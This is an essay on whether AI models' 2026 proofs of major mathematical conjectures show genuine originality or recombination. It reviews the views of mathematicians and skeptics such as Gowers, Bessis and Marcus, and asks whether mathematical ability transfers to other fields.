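Roman Sauer found his own work in two of OpenAI's October solutions. His favourite trick replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat at close range) with a layered object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it with Sabine Braun in a paper on curvature, which Hannah Alpert then extended. The trick and both papers appear in the solutions, which Sauer called "deeply creative", to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Template retrieval would explain reusing a trick on a similar problem much better than it explains how a model came to apply this one to two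 such distant problems.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may involve more than recombining known ideas. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is intractable to get even slightly closer to the best answer than one standard method does. Researchers in this area often write a possible answer in a highly redundant code, so that a few random checks will probably expose a mistake.

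In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes text messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. On the night of the release, she wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", different from the field's familiar "long" and "short" codes. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had GPT-6 Astra assemble the main claims about the construction from statements scattered through the text.

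If that first impression holds up, the model has produced a new definition, but conceptual novelty also requires that people use it. Moshkovitz suspects that a proof with a more natural code may exist, and researchers might well prefer that one. The existing proof has a Lean certificate, but this doesn't show whether the proof is original.

It is too early to judge the Riemann proof. Claude's chain of theta lifts adapts Stepanov's method, so it looks like recombination. But it also supplies a counterpart to a repeated zero, which whole numbers had lacked, and number theorists may find other uses for that. Persiflage thinks they can only now start to find out: "Now the work on RH can begin."

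On 5 September, Tao proposed a new competition for AI companies, to be won by the first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than a solution. Judging it would be slow. Leech and colleagues report that a later paper and four others in the October release already build on the quasi-Riemann theorem, but a mathematician can use a theorem without using any idea from its proof. Aaronson has no doubt that people will do new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understand them. The fourth version of the skeptics' claim depends on whether that prediction comes true.

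### Are models mainly good at finding counterexamples?

In August 2026, Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous problems solved by models had counterexamples as solutions. His examples were the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the non-sofic group and the Ramsey numbers in OpenAI's list of ten. He acknowledged that models had also proved difficult general statements. But if models were much better at finding counterexamples than at proving such statements, a skeptic could say that they search well but reason less well.

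Gowers saw that this hypothesis needs a definition of "counterexample", and that the obvious one doesn't work. On that definition, a counterexample to the claim that every object of a certain type has a certain property is an object of that type without the property. But this would also count proofs of some theorems as finding counterexamples, such as Vinogradov's proof that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. The negation of his theorem is that for every whole number N, some odd number larger than N is not a sum of three primes. Vinogradov showed that this is false for some N, which makes that N a counterexample to the negation.

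Gowers resolves this by asking which object the solver was working on. Vinogradov took an arbitrary large number and showed how to write it as a sum of three primes, dealing with N only afterwards. The solver of the unit distance problem, by contrast, had to build arrangements of points. This distinction seems right, but it depends on how the solver approached the problem, and a model's reasoning trace is an unreliable guide to that.

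A counterexample can also require a lot of theory. Nobody could have found the unit distance construction by trying arrangements one by one, because the proof needs an infinite tower of number fields to show that suitable arrangements exist. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not show that models succeed by search.

The October release is a harder test of the hypothesis than the few cases Gowers had. Only 21% of its results are counterexamples, so models clearly do much more than find counterexamples. Among famous results since August, the Navier–Stokes blowup and the four-dimensional Poincaré result fit the pattern, but the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture do not.

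A weaker hypothesis, that models succeed more often when a counterexample exists, could still be true. Testing it with the 21% figure requires knowing how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI tried have a counterexample as their solution. The table shows three possibilities, counting each group of results as one solved problem.

| Share of the 4,000 problems that a counterexample would settle | Success rate on those problems | Success rate on the rest |
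|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.5% | 8.2% |
| 21% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 40% | 4.9% | 12.3% |

Nobody knows what share of the conjectures are false, since most of the problems are still open. Mathematicians usually conjecture what they believe to be true, so the share could well be below 21%, in which case the pattern Gowers noticed would be real.

Qi Guo, in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), suggests why he might have. Guo puts counterexamples first in a list of what AI tools do well, and says the items all have an explicit local objective, so the model can test a candidate and reject it. But a step in a general proof can have such an objective too, which may be why the difference in October was not larger.

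Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced a very large number of results, because they work so quickly. He expected his post to become outdated soon, and eight weeks later results did appear in such numbers.

### Theorems and definitions

In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis argues that theorems are not the real product of mathematics. Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, uses his own work as evidence. He ranks Theorem 0.5, from an old preprint, as his second-best result. Its proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory once the preliminaries are in place. The preliminaries were even easier, because they mostly involved rewriting about a dozen classical papers with slightly more general axioms.

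He says the hard part was sensing that something like Theorem 0.5 should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. One of the definitions from that preprint then became the "magic ingredient" in his proof of a classical conjecture, and the proof made his reputation. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

On this view, mathematicians reward hard theorems because a person who proves one has usually done conceptual work along the way. Najib Idrissi, in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), notes that Tao makes a related point with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. A model might prove a hard theorem without doing that conceptual work, so the proof seems to be weaker evidence of conceptual ability in a model than in a person, though it is still some evidence.

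Judging mathematics by the understanding it produces may look like a convenient response to AI's success at proving theorems, but the standard is older than the models. Idrissi points out that William Thurston was already asking in 1994 how mathematicians advance human understanding, as opposed to how they prove theorems. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), Henry Cohn argues that understanding also matters in practice, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to ask. However, the profession did not apply this standard consistently to people. Bessis himself describes an unwritten rule that definitions earn no credit and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

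Idrissi mostly agrees with Bessis but thinks knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains nothing. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

There is little evidence yet on whether models can build theories. Idrissi, who uses them heavily, has seen little sustained theory-building and little ability to decide which results should organize a paper. But he is one user, and he wrote before the October release. That release could not have shown much theory-building, because OpenAI gave the model problems that other people had formulated. Nicholas Williams points out in the Proofs and Prompts collection that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. To test whether a model can do that, a laboratory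 would have to give it a subject instead of a question, then wait to see whether anyone used what it wrote.

### The same standard for human proofs

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." A proof can evidently match the best human work without introducing a new concept.

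Most human proofs introduce no new concepts either. Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and use them again and again. Bessis's celebrated proof used a definition that he already had. If recombination means using only concepts already in the literature, most published papers are recombination. The third version of the skeptics' claim could therefore be true without distinguishing models from the typical research mathematician. The fourth version compares models with a much smaller group, the people who develop new theories.

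Some proposed standards would exclude machines by definition. Guo suggests subtracting from a human paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce and giving credit only for what remains. This is a somewhat reasonable way to assess people, but it is circular as a definition of originality because anything a model managed to do would stop counting.

Nestor Guillen, in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), regards language models as cultural technologies and thinks mathematicians can take communal pride when a model produces a novel idea. As support, he cites the fluid blowup results, which draw on ideas from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But Buckmaster and Alpöge drew on the same ideas, so reliance on earlier work does not distinguish a model's mathematics from a person's.

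The models compare less favourably on understanding than on originality. A commenter on Persiflage's post answered Conrad's complaint about the Riemann proof by saying that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands all of it. The parallel is only partial, because people wrote and understood each part of the classification, whereas large parts of the original Riemann proof had no human author who understood them.

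### What Marcus, Kambhampati and Mitchell argue now

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson accuses skeptics of a "neverending shell game", saying after each result that nobody ever denied it was possible. Whether this is fair depends on the skeptic. He later gave his post on the Riemann proof an ironic title about "stochastic parrots", and had to add a note because many readers took it seriously.

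| Skeptic | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Networks fail far from their training examples; "world-class" AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" (2025, with Davis) | The Riemann proof needed an expert and Lean, and may not generalize |
| Subbarao Kambhampati | Language models retrieve; o1 is an "approximate reasoner" (2024) | Reasoning models also retrieve, approximately |
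| Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning models can pass puzzle tests through surface-level shortcuts | They work, but their written reasoning may not show how |

Marcus responded to the October release within a day. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its procedure or the system's design, training or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked. Wilton, who is not a professional AI skeptic, also objected to the missing failure rate.

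OpenAI's total number of problems tried gives only a rough success rate, and Leech and colleagues found that only ten proofs came with their prompts. The number of attempts behind the ten August results is known only from a rumour, reported by Persiflage in *OpenAI, updated* (2026), that it was about 500.

In November, Marcus wrote in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that the result was "truly, genuinely amazing", but he also listed reasons not to read too much into it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that hundreds of people had spent years building. The proof was very long, and Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept in it.

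Marcus is right about the guidance, by Alpöge's own account, but Slashdot reported that almost all of the October results needed only one prompt. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Marcus could answer that the biggest results are different. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have needed much more computing power or attention than the rest.

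The length of the proof is a weaker argument because most of the original was not essential, as Anthropic's much shorter version showed within days.

Marcus also compared the result to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he described as brute force that did not generalize to much else. Buckmaster had already called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", in a statement that De Toffoli and Duede quote, but without Marcus's point about generality. One weakness of the comparison is that Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas OpenAI says a general-purpose model solved the unit distance problem, and people use Claude for all sorts of work.

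Aaronson's accusation partly fits Marcus. The November post cites a 2024 prediction, correct so far, that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, but it does not mention "pure fantasy". However, Marcus and Davis had already doubted in 2025 that the olympiad techniques would work on other kinds of problems, so Marcus's doubts about generality are not a retreat.

Kambhampati's group set o1 apart from mere retrievers in 2024, but in the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay on AI reasoning, he describes reasoning models as doing "approximate retrieval" too, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. He still said of the unit distance proof that "we are in wondrous times". He explains that training supplies ever more examples of what reasoning steps look like, and that a model fails when a problem needs more steps than its training prepared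 it for, a limit he calls the "inference horizon".

Kambhampati's account may correctly describe what happens inside a model, but it is as hard to use for prediction as Marcus's "far enough", because newer models keep moving the limit and nobody can say in advance where it lies. He still calls the process "retrieval", though the word now covers far more than it did when he applied it to GPT-4. Retrieving fragments and assembling them into a proof nobody had found is hard to distinguish from recombination.

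Mitchell makes the most limited claims. In the same essay, she says that reasoning models work, but that their traces may not reflect what happens inside them and contain much unnecessary text. None of this implies that models fail on new problems, so the 2026 results are not evidence against her view.

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Marcus now mainly argues that Lean and Mathlib are of little use in biology, business or robotics, because formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. He quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

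It is fairly clear that strong models can do mathematics without a checker while they work on a problem, though they may still depend on one during training. In July 2025, two systems wrote gold-medal proofs in ordinary English without formal tools. In The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*, Google DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen says that symbols and systems like Lean are tools people learn to use, not the core of intelligence. When Quanta Magazine asked Bubeck whether Lean had verified the unit distance proof along the way, he answered that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean."

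The Decoder notes that verifiers may have played a part in training the 2025 systems. Kambhampati's hypothesis would also explain why progress has been steady in mathematics and programming, where training can use checkable answers, which a negotiation does not offer. This is the best argument that mathematics makes the models look more capable than they are.

Some evidence suggests that training can work without a perfect checker. OpenAI's olympiad team reportedly applied reinforcement learning to tasks whose results are hard to check, and writing a proof in prose is one such task. A proof is still far easier to grade than a business plan, because two competent readers will usually agree about it eventually.

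Researchers could measure transfer directly by training two copies of a model that differ only in how much mathematics they are trained on, then comparing them on unrelated tasks. The closest existing results come from small models or from comparisons between models that differ in many ways. On arithmetic with altered rules, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the general version. By contrast, o1-preview solved more than half of the renamed block-stacking puzzles that GPT-4 had failed to solve, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its mathematics training contributed.

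Guo points to a large gap between two tests from Chollet's series. Leading systems scored roughly 90–93% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where people average about 66%. On the interactive ARC-AGI-3, they scored about 8 to 30 on a scale where the human baseline is 100. Guo also cites studies in which weak players beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting a persistent blind spot. Both cases show that a system can do extremely well on one kind of test and poorly on a related one. They do not show that mathematical training fails to transfer, because no one isolated its effect.

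Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, accepts something like Marcus's boundary but draws the opposite conclusion. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Whether the methods extend that far is still a guess, but he is right that much more than mathematics can be checked. Engineers can test software and circuit designs, and an accountant can check much of a tax return.

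Mitchell raises a problem that would remain even if the abilities did transfer. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, which works although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. This matters less in mathematics, because people can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. A doctor often can't check a model's diagnosis in time, and so has to know whether the process behind it is reliable. "You want the right answer for the right reason," Mitchell says, "so you can trust these things."
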